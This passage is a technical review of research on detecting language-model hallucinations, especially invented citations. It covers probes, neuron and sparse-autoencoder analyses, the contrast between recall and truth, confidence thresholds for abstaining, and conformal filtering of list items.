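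Evidence from other tasks is mixed on whether error detectors transfer. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained detectors on six tasks. The detectors averaged an AUROC of 0.783 on the task they were trained on and 0.563 on the others. But the tasks ranged from trivia to judging the sentiment of financial news and finding security flaws in code, so they differed in far more than subject. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) also found poor transfer between most tasks, but detectors trained on one set of factual questions did transfer to other such sets. Recalling an author and recalling a year are both factual recall, so there might be some transfer between them too.

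**Cues in the text.** A probe may detect an error from the words alone, without using any sign of what the model has learned. The year probe is the clearest case because it works best at layer 2, where the model has done little processing. The digits of the year should predict many of the errors on their own, since recent references are wrong more often.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls the score achievable from the input alone a "floor", and found that the text largely explained some of four well-known probing results. Chen and colleagues do not report one. A floor is essential here because the text-only classifier in Naser's audit performed well, although it judged whole references rather than single fields.

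A probe can also score well in early layers without detecting truth. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports probes that separated simple true and false statements almost perfectly from layer 4 onward. When the statements contained a "not", the same probes got nearly every comparison backwards at layers 4–10. They transferred well to these statements only in the middle layers.

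The author probe's performance is harder to explain by the text alone. Its AUROC rose from 0.892 at layer 8 to 0.935 at layer 46, so later layers seem to add some information. This could be recall of who wrote the paper or a better reading of how the names fit the title.

All of the hidden states come from the model rereading a finished reference, without the original request or the rest of the list. Chen and colleagues ask whether an error is detectable before the model writes it, but their probes use hidden states at the field's tokens, which already contain the error. Answering that question would require probing the hidden state just before the first author's name.

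A probe might also fail to transfer between fields because their order gives it different evidence at each one, even if the model uses the same process to recall them all. The model reads the title first, so the hidden states there can't reflect whether the authors fit it. The DOI comes last, so the hidden states there can reflect all the other fields.

### How the study selects neurons

Each layer of Qwen2.5-32B contains a block that computes 27,648 numbers for every token. These numbers are the activations of its neurons. The block multiplies each activation $a_n$ by a fixed vector $w_n$, adds up the results to get an output $y$, and adds $y$ to the hidden state. A neuron's contribution is its size relative to the whole output:

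$$\text{CETT}_n=\frac{|a_n|\,\lVert w_n\rVert}{\lVert y\rVert}$$

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, used this measure to find neurons that predict wrong answers to trivia questions. Chen and colleagues adapted the method to single fields:

1. They averaged each neuron's contribution over the tokens of a field, which gave about 1.77 million numbers per reference.
2. They trained a classifier to predict errors, with a penalty that sets most of its weights to zero.
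3. They repeated this on 20 random halves of the data and kept neurons that the classifier used in more than 60% of the runs.
4. Of these, they kept the neurons whose larger contributions predicted an error.

This left 224 neurons for titles, 78 for authors, 129 for years, 51 for venues and 30 for DOIs. With randomly shuffled labels, no neuron passed the third step.

Such neurons predict errors, but others may do so equally well. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the original trivia method on a small Google model. The method selected 22 neurons, and 19 of them had a correlation above 0.7 with a neuron it had left out. The neurons selected for general web questions and for biomedical questions didn't overlap, yet a detector trained on the web questions had an AUROC of 0.809 on the biomedical ones. Finding different neurons for authors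 and titles would therefore be weak evidence of different mechanisms.

Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, found that in four models answering medical questions, 500 random neurons from one layer detected errors almost as well as the best selection. However, the study pooled question sets with very different error rates, from 5% to 74% for the model Meditron. A score based only on which set a question came from would have an AUROC of 0.77 for that model, compared with 0.796 for the best probe. The random neurons may mostly have identified the question set.

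### What happens when the neurons change

To test whether the selected neurons cause errors, Chen and colleagues multiplied their activations by a factor $\beta$ while Qwen2.5-32B wrote new references:

$$a_n'=\beta\,a_n$$

With $\beta=0$ a neuron is off, and with $\beta=4$ its effect is four times as strong. Each condition covered 10 topics, two citation styles and five references per list, or about 100 references. The table shows accuracy in the field whose neurons the researchers changed:

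| Field | Unchanged | Neurons off | Neurons at four times normal | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3% | 82.8% | 4.7% | 59.9% |
| Authors | 17.5% | 23.7% | 8.5% | 15.3% |
| Year | 48.5% | 46.5% | 27.7% | 40.8% |
| Venue | 41.2% | 35.1% | 31.6% | 35.2% |
| DOI | 54.6% | 55.2% | 38.1% | 49.1% |

Amplifying the title neurons cut title accuracy from 76.3% to 4.7%, a fall far too large to be chance. This clearly disrupts the model, but it doesn't show that these neurons normally cause title errors. Author accuracy also fell to 0% and DOI accuracy to 2.4%. That could be because an invented title has no correct authors or DOI, or because amplification damages recall in general. Gao and colleagues warn that strong amplification may push a model into internal states unlike any it normally has. Chen and colleagues didn't amplify random neurons, which would have shown how much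 damage any such change does.

The effects are also not specific to each field. Amplifying the DOI neurons raised author accuracy to 23.7%, the same level reached by switching off the author neurons. Switching off the year neurons raised author accuracy to 23.2% but lowered year accuracy.

**Suppression.** The gains from switching neurons off are small in absolute terms. The percentages correspond to 74 correct titles out of 97 before the change and 82 out of 99 after it, and to 17 and then 23 correct author lists out of 97. Treating references as independent, the 95% margin of error on either gain is about ±11 percentage points, so both are compatible with no effect. The real margin is probably wider because the references come from only 10 topics, and title accuracy ranges from near 0% to over 90% between topics. (The sampled topics were unusually easy: the model got 76.3% of their titles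 right, compared with 45.8% for lists of five on all 50 topics.)

Chen and colleagues instead compare suppression with switching off random neurons, and find a mean advantage of 8.6 points for suppression ($p=0.062$). Much of that advantage arises because switching off random neurons reduced accuracy. Title accuracy fell by 16.4 points, which is surprising because the random changes affected at most a few hundred of 1.77 million neurons. Compared with the unchanged model, suppression raised accuracy in the targeted field by only 1.0 point on average ($p=0.31$ on the same test), because losses on years and venues offset most of the gains.

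Larger experiments give little evidence that suppression corrects errors. Cavus and colleagues used 500 questions and five random seeds per condition. Switching off the selected neurons lowered accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2% on trivia and from 48.6% to 47.7% on biomedical questions. Vankadaru and colleagues tried several ways of changing the activations in 16 combinations of model and question set, and none did significantly better than the controls. These studies used other models and single-answer questions, so they don't rule out an effect on references.

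Even a reliable gain in author accuracy wouldn't show that the model had become better at recalling authors. It writes a new list in each condition, so it may be choosing better-known papers whose authors it could already recall. A better test would hold the titles fixed and have the model fill in only the authors, with and without the selected neurons. Detecting a rise from 17.5% to 23.7% with 80% probability would take roughly 660 independent references per condition, on topics not used to select the neurons.

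## Whether the internal signal reflects recall or truth

Probes can pick out many of a model's invented names, dates and authors. Results like these support an argument that a model knows which items it made up:

1. Hidden states separate true items from false ones.
2. They do so because recalling a fact and inventing one are different processes inside the model.
3. So the model in some sense knows which items it invented.

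Hidden states contain such a signal, although its strength varies a lot between models. But recalling and inventing aren't always different processes. Some false answers come from strong learned associations, and inside the model they look much like correct answers. A probe that detects recall will miss many of them.

### What hidden states add to the text

A probe could predict errors just by recognising hard questions, which a classifier could also do from the words alone. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) therefore compared classifiers that used only the question with probes that read the hidden state just before the first token of the answer. In Llama 3.2 3B, the probe beat the best text classifier by 24.9 percentage points of accuracy on PopQA, a set of questions about famous and obscure subjects, and by 21.3 points on TriviaQA. In Qwen3-1.7B,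 the margins were only 4.4 and 9.6 points. In a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights, the margin on PopQA was 5.8 points, so size doesn't seem to explain the difference between the Llama and Qwen3 results.

Llama's signal also carried over between question sets. Kazei's probes for Llama kept 81% of their advantage over always guessing the more common outcome when applied to question sets outside their training data. On average, the probes for Qwen and Gemma did worse than that guess. Kazei suggests Llama 3's training is responsible, because Meta taught the model to decline questions it had answered confidently but wrongly. That explanation is plausible but untested, and the model families differ in many other ways.

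*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studies models that run the same layers several times for each token. Among answers that hadn't stated a conclusion after 48 tokens, a probe predicted whether the conclusion would be right with an AUROC of 0.758. Surface features of the text did about as well across questions, but some signal remained in comparisons between two answers to the same question. Only 45 of the 412 answers were wrong, so the AUROC is imprecise.

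### Features for known and unknown names

A sparse autoencoder is a tool for breaking a hidden state into simpler parts. Researchers train it to approximate each hidden state $h$ as a sum of a few directions chosen from many thousands:

$$h\approx b+\sum_j a_j(h)\,d_j$$

Each direction $d_j$ is called a feature, and $a_j(h)$ measures how active it is. For any one token, nearly all the activations are zero. People can often tell what a feature represents from the text that activates it.

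Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features that respond to whether a model can recall facts about a name. They asked two Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. The researchers dropped everything in between. They then scored each feature by

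$$s_j=P(a_j>0\mid\text{unknown})-P(a_j>0\mid\text{known})$$

and selected the feature whose lowest score across the four types of entity was highest. They found a feature for known entities in the same way, with the sign reversed.

The resulting features are quite general. In Gemma 2 2B, the known-entity feature is active on *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine", while the unknown-entity feature is active on "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The unknown-entity feature was also more active, and the known-entity feature less active, on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

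To test whether the features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues added a multiple of a feature's direction to the hidden state:

$$h'=h+\alpha\,d_j$$

Adding the unknown-entity direction made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B decline almost every question, even one about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known-entity direction slightly reduced refusals. In one example, the model had declined to answer a question about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown, but it invented an answer when the known-entity direction was added. The added vectors were about twice as large as the hidden state, so they could have effects that never occur naturally. But removing the unknown-entity direction from the model's weights also sharply reduced refusals, which is better evidence that the model normally uses that direction. Effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

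Ferrando and colleagues also found a possible mechanism. Some parts of the model copy facts about an entity from its name to the place where the answer begins. These parts attend less to the name when the entity is unknown, and adding the unknown-entity direction made them attend less to known names too.

This supports the idea that recall and invention differ inside the model. But these features indicate whether a name is familiar, and the model can still give a wrong answer about a familiar name. The feature activates at the end of a player's name, before the model gives a birthplace, so its activation there is the same whether the birthplace is right or wrong. To detect errors about familiar entities, the researchers needed another signal, and they found a feature in an earlier Gemma chat model that is active on text about undisclosed information, such as a fire whose cause is still under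 investigation. It separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.732.

The models also made poor use of this information when asked about it directly. Gemma 2 2B still tended to answer "yes" to the question "Are you sure you know" followed by an unknown name. Adding the features' directions shifted the answer only slightly.

### A default refusal that familiar names switch off

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a similar account of Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, a group of features pushes the model to reply that it doesn't have enough information. When a question mentions a familiar person, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, known-entity features suppress this default and the model answers. The invented name "Michael Batkin" doesn't activate those features, so the model declines. When the researchers artificially activated the known-entity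 features, Claude consistently claimed that Batkin plays chess.

On this account, a model can invent an answer because it recognises a name but hasn't learned the relevant fact. For example, when asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he didn't write. Known-entity features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer.

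The signal that normally prevents invention can also cause it, because it reflects something closer to whether a name is familiar than whether the answer is correct. Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

### Errors that resemble recall

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tested how much the difference between recall and truth matters for detection. They distinguish two kinds of false answer. An associated hallucination comes from a strong learned link to the subject, so a model might write that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two names often occur together. An unassociated hallucination has no such link, as when a model that has learned nothing about a Brenda Johnston writes that she was born in Portland.

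The researchers sorted errors in four steps:

1. They took 12,293 facts about people from the database Wikidata and turned each into an unfinished sentence about the person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth.
2. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B completed the sentences, and the researchers checked the answers.
3. They blocked attention to the person's name, so that the model could no longer draw on it when predicting the answer, and recorded how far the predicted probabilities changed.
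4. They labelled an error associated if this change exceeded the average change for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise.

The measure of change is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If $P$ and $Q$ are the next-token probabilities before and after blocking, and $M=(P+Q)/2$, then

$$\text{JS}(P,Q)=\frac12\sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{M(x)}+\frac12\sum_x Q(x)\ln\frac{Q(x)}{M(x)}$$

This measure is 0 if blocking the name changes nothing and reaches its maximum of $\ln 2$ if the two sets of predictions don't overlap. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

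Cheang and colleagues then tested how well various signals separate each kind of error from correct answers. These are the AUROCs for Llama:

| Signal | Unassociated | Associated |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last token before the answer | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Hidden state at the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Fame of the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
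| Agreement between five answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |

Every signal detects unassociated hallucinations well and associated ones poorly. Results for Mistral are similar, with last-token AUROCs of 0.92 for unassociated hallucinations and 0.63 for associated ones. In the later layers, hidden states for unassociated hallucinations form a separate cluster, while those for associated hallucinations overlap almost completely with those for correct answers.

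The sorting rule affects these scores because all associated hallucinations lie above the threshold and all unassociated ones lie at or below it, while correct answers lie on both sides. Suppose half of the correct answers fall on each side, and right and wrong answers on the same side depend equally on the name. A probe that measured only this dependence would then reach an AUROC of 0.75 in both comparisons. The 0.93 for unassociated hallucinations is well above that, but the 0.69 for associated ones is below it and so may contain no information about truth.

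A high overall score can hide this weakness. About 16% of Llama's errors were associated hallucinations. Weighting the two AUROCs for the last token by how common each kind of error is gives

$$0.84\times0.93+0.16\times0.69\approx0.89$$

which looks like a good detector. (This assumes one probe could do as well as the two separate ones. In practice, mixing both kinds of error in training lowered the AUROC on unassociated hallucinations from about 0.9 to 0.8.)

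Associated hallucinations mostly concern famous people. They made up 14% of Llama's answers about the best-known third of subjects, but only 1% of its answers about the least-known third. Cheang and colleagues conclude that such errors may be common in practice, because people tend to ask about popular subjects. That's a reasonable concern, but unassociated hallucinations were more than twice as common even for the best-known subjects, at 34% of answers.

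### Teaching a model to decline

If a model could tell its false answers from its true ones, training should teach it to decline the false ones. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 unassociated hallucinations and 1,000 correct answers, replacing each hallucination with a refusal. On new questions, the model declined 82% of those that had produced unassociated hallucinations but only 28% of those that had produced associated ones. The rate for associated hallucinations was close to the 29.5% for questions the model had previously answered correctly.

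Training on associated hallucinations instead didn't solve the problem. The model then declined only 33% of the questions behind new associated hallucinations and 23.5% of those behind unassociated ones. This suggests the model had no common pattern to learn, though one pass through 1,000 examples was a fairly weak attempt.

The study covers two models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and four types of fact, each stated in a single sentence. It doesn't test long answers or confidence that the models express in words.

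In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) provide causal evidence by controlling the associations in the training data. They trained small models on profiles of fictional people, in which a surname determined a detail such as birthplace with probability $\rho$ and the detail was otherwise random. Some detectors worked well when $\rho$ was 0, but most, including linear probes, failed at $\rho=0.9$. Teaching the models to decline questions about unfamiliar people also became less effective as $\rho$ rose, and larger models did no better.

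In an ordinary question set, association was measured roughly by how often the names in a question and its answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. For GPT-OSS-20B and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, detection got steadily worse as association grew stronger, and most detectors were barely better than chance on the fifth of questions with the strongest association. Scale had not removed the problem in these two models.

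### Confident errors about facts the model has learned

A model may also give a wrong answer even when it has learned the right one. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, selected trivia questions that a model answered correctly and consistently over six attempts. They put each question into a distracting prompt. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In another, two students are taking a test that one of them only needs to pass.

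Depending on the model and the measure, 10–40% of the answers that became wrong had confidence above the threshold that best separated right from wrong answers. In the chat version of Mistral 7B, about a fifth of the errors in the school-project setting had a first-token probability of at least 0.9.

Any imperfect confidence measure will leave some errors above the threshold, so those percentages alone aren't evidence of a special kind of error. Better evidence is that the same questions tend to produce confident errors in both settings. For Mistral's chat version on TriviaQA, the two sets of confident errors overlapped by 36%, compared with 8% for randomly chosen errors, so noise alone is unlikely to explain the confident errors.

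These errors complicate the contrast between recalling and inventing, because the correct fact is in the weights but the prompt leads the model to produce something else. Simhi and colleagues measured confidence from the model's output, so a probe on the hidden states might still detect some of these errors. Asking the question again in a plain prompt might also help, since that is how the researchers established that the model had learned the answer.

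### A refusal feature but no invention feature

If models had a general internal sign of invention, a sparse autoencoder might find it. Kazei searched for one in Qwen3-1.7B in November 2026, using 784 questions of which the model answered 235 correctly and 402 incorrectly and declined 147. The search found a clear feature for refusals. It was active before every refusal, and also before 49% of the wrong answers. Adding its direction to the hidden state made the most likely first token a typical refusal opening in all 30 wrong answers tested. (Most of the model's refusals begin "As of my knowledge cutoff".)

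This feature seems to control the opening words more than the decision to decline. When Kazei pushed the hidden state along the feature's direction before wrong answers, nearly all the replies began like refusals, but only about a third ended as refusals, and in the rest the model went on to answer. A direction found by a probe had about the same effect, although it points a very different way. Forcing the opening words without changing any hidden state also had about the same effect.

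For wrong answers, none of the 32,768 features played a similar role. Features that were more active before wrong answers mostly reflected the topic or wording of the question. Kazei concludes that this model attempts an answer by default and invents one when the fact is missing. This is the opposite of Anthropic's account, in which declining is the default. Qwen refused only questions about events after its training data ended, so a cue about dates may have triggered the refusals. Llama 3.2 3B declined 97.5% of the questions of this type that it failed to answer correctly, which looks more like Claude's behaviour. A model's default may therefore depend on how its developers trained it.

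A signal may still exist even though Kazei didn't find a feature for it. The autoencoder reproduced only about half of the variation in the hidden states, and Kazei looked only at the moment before the answer. A sign of invention could appear later, at the invented name.

Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, seem to contradict Kazei, because they report that a small number of features drive hallucinations in Gemma 2 9B. But they chose those features differently. They scored each one by how much it favours a particular wrong token over the correct one:

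$$C_j=a_j\,d_j\cdot(u_{\text{wrong}}-u_{\text{correct}})$$

Here $u$ is the vector that the model uses to compute a token's score. If a model outputs "Obama was born in Chicago", a feature representing Chicago would get a high $C_j$, although it is equally active when the model correctly outputs "Obama worked in Chicago". The researchers kept the top 100 features out of 131,072 and trained a single probe on them. Such a set can help predict errors even if no single feature in it represents invention.

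### What a probe detects in another model's text

Obeso and colleagues found that their probes lost little accuracy when one model read text that another had written. They take this to mean that the probes capture general patterns of hallucination rather than signals specific to one model. A probe could stay accurate on another model's text by responding either to wording that is typical of inventions or to whether the reading model itself has learned about the entity. Neither would require any trace of how the text was written.

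Because a token's hidden states depend only on that token and the ones before it, a model that rereads the same prompt and answer computes the same hidden states as it did while writing the answer, apart from rounding. This leaves little room for a separate trace of having written the answer, though the states can contain a sign of how well each token matched the model's own predictions. Earlier hidden states also remain available when the model processes later tokens. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports a finding that fits this: models have some ability to recall earlier internal representations and distinguish them from text they were given.

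In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's hidden states reveal more about its own errors than another model's do. For each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they trained probes to predict whether the model would answer a question correctly. One probe read the model's own hidden states for the question, and others read those of different models.

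On full question sets, a model's own states had no reliable advantage. The models agreed in success or failure on about 80% of factual questions, so one model's chance of success was a good guide to another's. The researchers therefore ran a separate comparison on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these questions, a model's own states did better for facts but not for mathematics. In a version of the test that included a fourth, larger model, the average advantage on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, another set of factual questions, was 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC. This advantage first appeared roughly a quarter to two fifths of the way through the layers and grew in later ones.

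This is evidence that hidden states contain some information about what a particular model has learned. However, the comparison puts the other model's probe at a disadvantage. If that probe has learned to use the other model's own recall as a clue, the clue is misleading on every question where the two models differ. The advantage of the model's own probe on those questions therefore probably overstates how useful the model-specific information is. The probes also read only the question, so they can't be detecting a trace of writing the answer.

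### An experiment that could separate recall from truth

The clearest test would use models whose training data researchers control completely, as Hron and colleagues did with the Knowledge Graph. It could work like this:

1. Create a catalogue of fictional papers, and train two models on text that cites them. Each model gets its own half of the catalogue, in the same style.
2. For some papers, put a wrong author in many training documents and the right author in a few that are clearly marked as corrections.
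3. Have each model write lists of references, and let both models read all the lists after the same prompt.
4. Train probes only on correctly learned references and plain inventions, then test them on the exceptions below.

A signal for recall and a signal for truth would give different results on the exceptions:

| Reference | Recall signal | Truth signal |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and learned | Accepts | Accepts |
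| Plain invention | Flags | Flags |
| Correct by a lucky guess | Flags | Accepts |
| Wrong author, learned from the training data | Accepts | Flags |

Lucky guesses are an unfair test, because nothing a model has learned could indicate that an arbitrary guess is right. The wrong authors are more informative, because the corrections give the model enough information to identify the error. A probe that still accepts the wrong author is therefore responding to the strength of the association.

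Exchanging lists between the two models would show what each model's probe detects in the other's text. If the first model correctly cites a paper from its own half of the catalogue and the second model's probe flags the reference, the probe is responding to what the second model has learned; if the probe accepts the reference, it must be using the wording. Researchers could also insert the second model's inventions into the first model's lists. Both models' inventions would be false and unfamiliar to the first model, so if its probe scored the two sets differently, the probe would be responding to how strongly the first model had predicted each title.

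### Invented titles and famous authors

These results suggest that some invented references are much easier to detect than others. GPT-4's invented title *Program Semantics, Higher-Order Types, and Step Counting* resembles no particular paper. A model has learned no authors to connect with it, so known-entity features should be weak and the authors' names should vary between attempts. A famous researcher's name on somebody else's paper is harder to detect. The name and the title are both familiar and may often occur together in the training data, so a probe that detects familiarity would accept both.

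Nobody has tested this prediction directly on lists. Chen and colleagues' author probe worked best of their five field-specific probes, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the prediction, because the study didn't separate famous names from unfamiliar ones. Topaz and colleagues also found that wrong author lists on real papers typically contain invented co-authors after a correct first author, and unfamiliar co-authors should be among the easier errors to detect.

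It also isn't obvious how to apply Cheang and colleagues' method to a list. The natural words to block are the title when the model is generating an author, and perhaps the topic of the request when it is generating a title. A formulaic invented title, such as "A Survey of" followed by the topic, depends heavily on that topic, so it could count as an associated hallucination even though the paper doesn't exist.

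A constructed example shows what uneven detection would do to a list. Suppose that 100 references include 60 real ones, 30 unassociated hallucinations and 10 associated ones, and that a filter removes each kind at the same rate as the fine-tuned Llama declined it:

| Kind of reference | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 60 | 42.3 |
| Unassociated hallucination | 30 | 5.4 |
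| Associated hallucination | 10 | 7.2 |

The error rate falls from 40% to 23%, but associated hallucinations rise from a quarter of the errors to more than half. The remaining errors would tend to involve the most familiar names, which readers are least likely to question.

Asking the model separately who wrote a paper may catch some of these errors. The model that credits Karpathy with the ImageNet paper may well name the real authors when asked, because that paper is so famous. This works when the model retrieves a fact that contradicts the list, whereas a familiarity signal only reflects that the names are well known. It fails when the answer comes from the association itself, as when GPT-4 attributed an invented textbook to Hillier and Lieberman every time.

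## Deciding which items to keep

A score that separates real items from invented ones can serve as a filter, even if it misses some errors. Whoever uses the filter has to choose the minimum score for keeping an item, and whether a lower score removes only that item or the whole answer.

### Refusing a list or dropping entries from it

Refusing makes sense for a question with one answer, but refusing to give a list discards the real entries along with the invented ones. Here is a constructed list of ten references, seven of them real, in order of confidence:

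| Confidence | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | real | real | real | invented | real | real | real | invented | real | invented |

Refusing the request avoids the three invented references but loses all seven real ones. Dropping every entry with a confidence of 0.75 or less loses three real references and leaves one invented reference, which has a confidence of 0.84.

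Refusal gets more wasteful as lists get longer. If each of ten references has a 90% chance of being real, independently of the others, there is only a 35% chance that all ten are real. A model that answers only when its whole answer is probably right would therefore refuse, although on average nine of the ten would be real.

### The break-even confidence

Suppose a true item is worth 1 point, a false one costs $k$ points, and a dropped one counts for nothing. If an item is true with probability $p$, keeping it gains $p-k(1-p)$ points on average. This is positive when

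$$p>\frac{k}{1+k}$$

With $k=3$, the cutoff is 0.75. Someone who will look up every reference anyway loses little from a false one, so they might set $k=0.25$, which lowers the cutoff to 0.2. A lawyer preparing a court filing might set $k=19$, which raises it to 0.95.

With $k=3$, keeping every entry in the list above scores 7 − 9 = −2 points, refusing scores 0, and keeping only the entries above 0.75 scores 4 − 3 = 1.

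*Why Language Models Hallucinate* recommends stating such a rule in test instructions. The model should answer only if its confidence exceeds $t$, and it loses $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake. The paper gives a penalty of 2 for $t=0.75$, but the formula gives 3, as *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) points out. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses an equivalent rule. A right answer earns $1-\tau$ and a wrong one loses $\tau$, so answering raises the expected score when the probability $p$ of being right exceeds $\tau$.

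Without such instructions, a model uses its own threshold. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) estimates that Gemma 27B is as likely to answer as to abstain when its confidence is 38.6%. That threshold would be right if a mistake lost only 0.63 points. When told which threshold to use, the model adjusted, but it weighted its own confidence only about two thirds as heavily as the threshold.

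The break-even rule needs calibrated confidence as well as a good ranking. Halving every score in the list leaves the ranking and the AUROC unchanged, but no entry then reaches 0.75 and the rule drops all ten. If the scores are overconfident, so that items with a stated confidence of 0.9 are true only 60% of the time, the rule keeps those items and loses an average of 0.6 points on each.

### Conformal filtering

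Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, choose the cut from labelled answers, so their method works even if the scores aren't calibrated. It is a form of conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses past cases to limit how often a prediction fails. Applied to lists, the method has four steps:

1. Collect $n$ answers, score every item, and check whether each item is true.
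2. For each answer, find the lowest threshold above which every item is true. This is the score of the highest-scoring false item, or 0 if the answer has no false items.
3. Choose an allowed error rate $\alpha$. Sort the $n$ thresholds from lowest to highest and take the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. In each new answer, keep only the items that score above this value.

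For example, suppose that nine labelled lists have these thresholds:

0.30, 0.42, 0.51, 0.58, 0.66, 0.73, 0.79, **0.86**, 0.94

With an error allowance of 20%, the position is $10\times0.8=8$, so the cutoff is 0.86. In the list of ten references, this keeps the first three, which are all real, and drops the other four real ones and the three invented ones.

Step 3 relies on the new list having a threshold too, although it is still unknown. If the new list comes from the same source as the other nine, its threshold is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined order. There is therefore an 8/10 probability that it is no higher than the eighth of the nine known thresholds, in which case every item above the cut is true.

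In general, the method guarantees that

$$P(\text{every item kept in the new answer is true})\ge 1-\alpha$$

If no two thresholds are equal, the probability also exceeds $1-\alpha$ by at most $1/(n+1)$. The guarantee requires the labelled answers and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Drawing them all at random from the same pool of requests satisfies this. Items in the same answer can depend on each other, because the calculation treats each answer as one unit.

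The 80% in this guarantee refers to whole answers, not to the share of kept items that are true. An answer counts as a success if it contains nothing false, even if all its items were removed. An item counts as true if the labeller marked it as true.

The 80% is also an average over the possible sets of labelled answers. With only nine answers, about one set in twenty would produce a cut that succeeds less than 57% of the time. Mohri and Hashimoto calibrated on 25 answers, and the measured success rate still had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across random splits. Nine answers are also too few for an error allowance below 10%, because the formula would then require a tenth threshold.

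### Why the guarantee can fail for one topic

The guaranteed success rate is an average over all requests. As with calibration, results can be poor on some topics even when the average is good, and someone who asks only about those topics gets the lower rate.

Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the basic method with a target of 80% in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*. It succeeded on 85% of biographies of people with often-viewed Wikipedia pages but only 74% of those with rarely viewed pages. It succeeded on 73% of medical questions with a high risk of false claims.

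The simplest remedy is to sort requests into groups and calculate a separate cut for each. The guarantee then holds within every group, but someone has to define the groups in advance and label enough answers in each. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) use a more flexible version, in which a regression sets the cut from features of the request and the answer. When they tested it on biographies, this version kept more claims about people whose pages are often viewed and fewer about obscure people.

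Cherian and colleagues also let the promised success rate vary. When they asked GPT-3.5 how often people need a shingles vaccine, promising 90% meant removing nearly the whole answer, whereas promising 63% preserved almost all of it. Their method predicts the rate needed to keep at least 70% of the claims, then calibrates it so that answers with a promised rate of 60–65% are free of false claims about that often. Across the medical questions, the promised rates ranged from 50% to 85%. These answers are more informative than empty ones, but they still fall short for a reader who needs 90%.

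No grouping helps if new requests differ from the labelled ones in an unforeseen way. Noh and colleagues calibrated their method on easier medical questions and tested it on harder ones, again with a target of 80%. It succeeded on only 65–77% of answers, depending on the group. Reweighting the labelled answers to resemble the new ones raised this to 75–84%.

In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem when the labelled claims came from GPT-4 and the new ones from a small Qwen3 model. The success rate could fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics. A cutoff calibrated on one model's lists may therefore be wrong for that model's successor.

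### How much true content a filter removes

Mohri and Hashimoto had GPT-4 write 50 biographies and checked every claim by hand. They scored each claim by how many of five alternative answers contained it. Removing the low-scoring claims raised the share of biographies without a false claim from about a quarter to about 80%, and kept around half of the claims. On questions people had typed into Google, removing a quarter of the claims raised the share of answers without a false claim by about 15 percentage points.

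Later studies report much heavier losses. Noh and colleagues compared the share of claims kept by three methods:

| Answers | Target | Basic method | Cherian and colleagues, fixed target | Noh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 80% | 6% | 56% | 71% |
| Medical | 90% | 2% | 31% | 50% |
| Biographies | 80% | 2% | 19% | 43% |
| Biographies | 90% | 1% | 11% | 25% |

The basic method keeps half of the claims in one study and 2% in the other, for the same kind of text and the same target. Labelling may explain part of this gap. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled claims by hand, whereas the larger set of biographies has automatic labels. One true claim wrongly marked false can raise an answer's threshold a lot if the claim has a high score. If a labeller makes this mistake on 2% of true claims, 40% of answers with 25 true claims contain at least one.

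Noh and colleagues' method multiplies the scores together instead of applying a cut to each item. If items are independent and their scores calibrated, the product is the chance that all of them are true. In the list of ten references, the first two have a product of 0.97 × 0.93 = 0.90, and adding the third lowers it to 0.79, just below a target of 0.80. A random step at the boundary would usually add the third anyway, so that the success rate matches the target exactly. The method then calibrates the cut on the product using labelled answers, so the guarantee doesn't rely on independence or calibrated scores.

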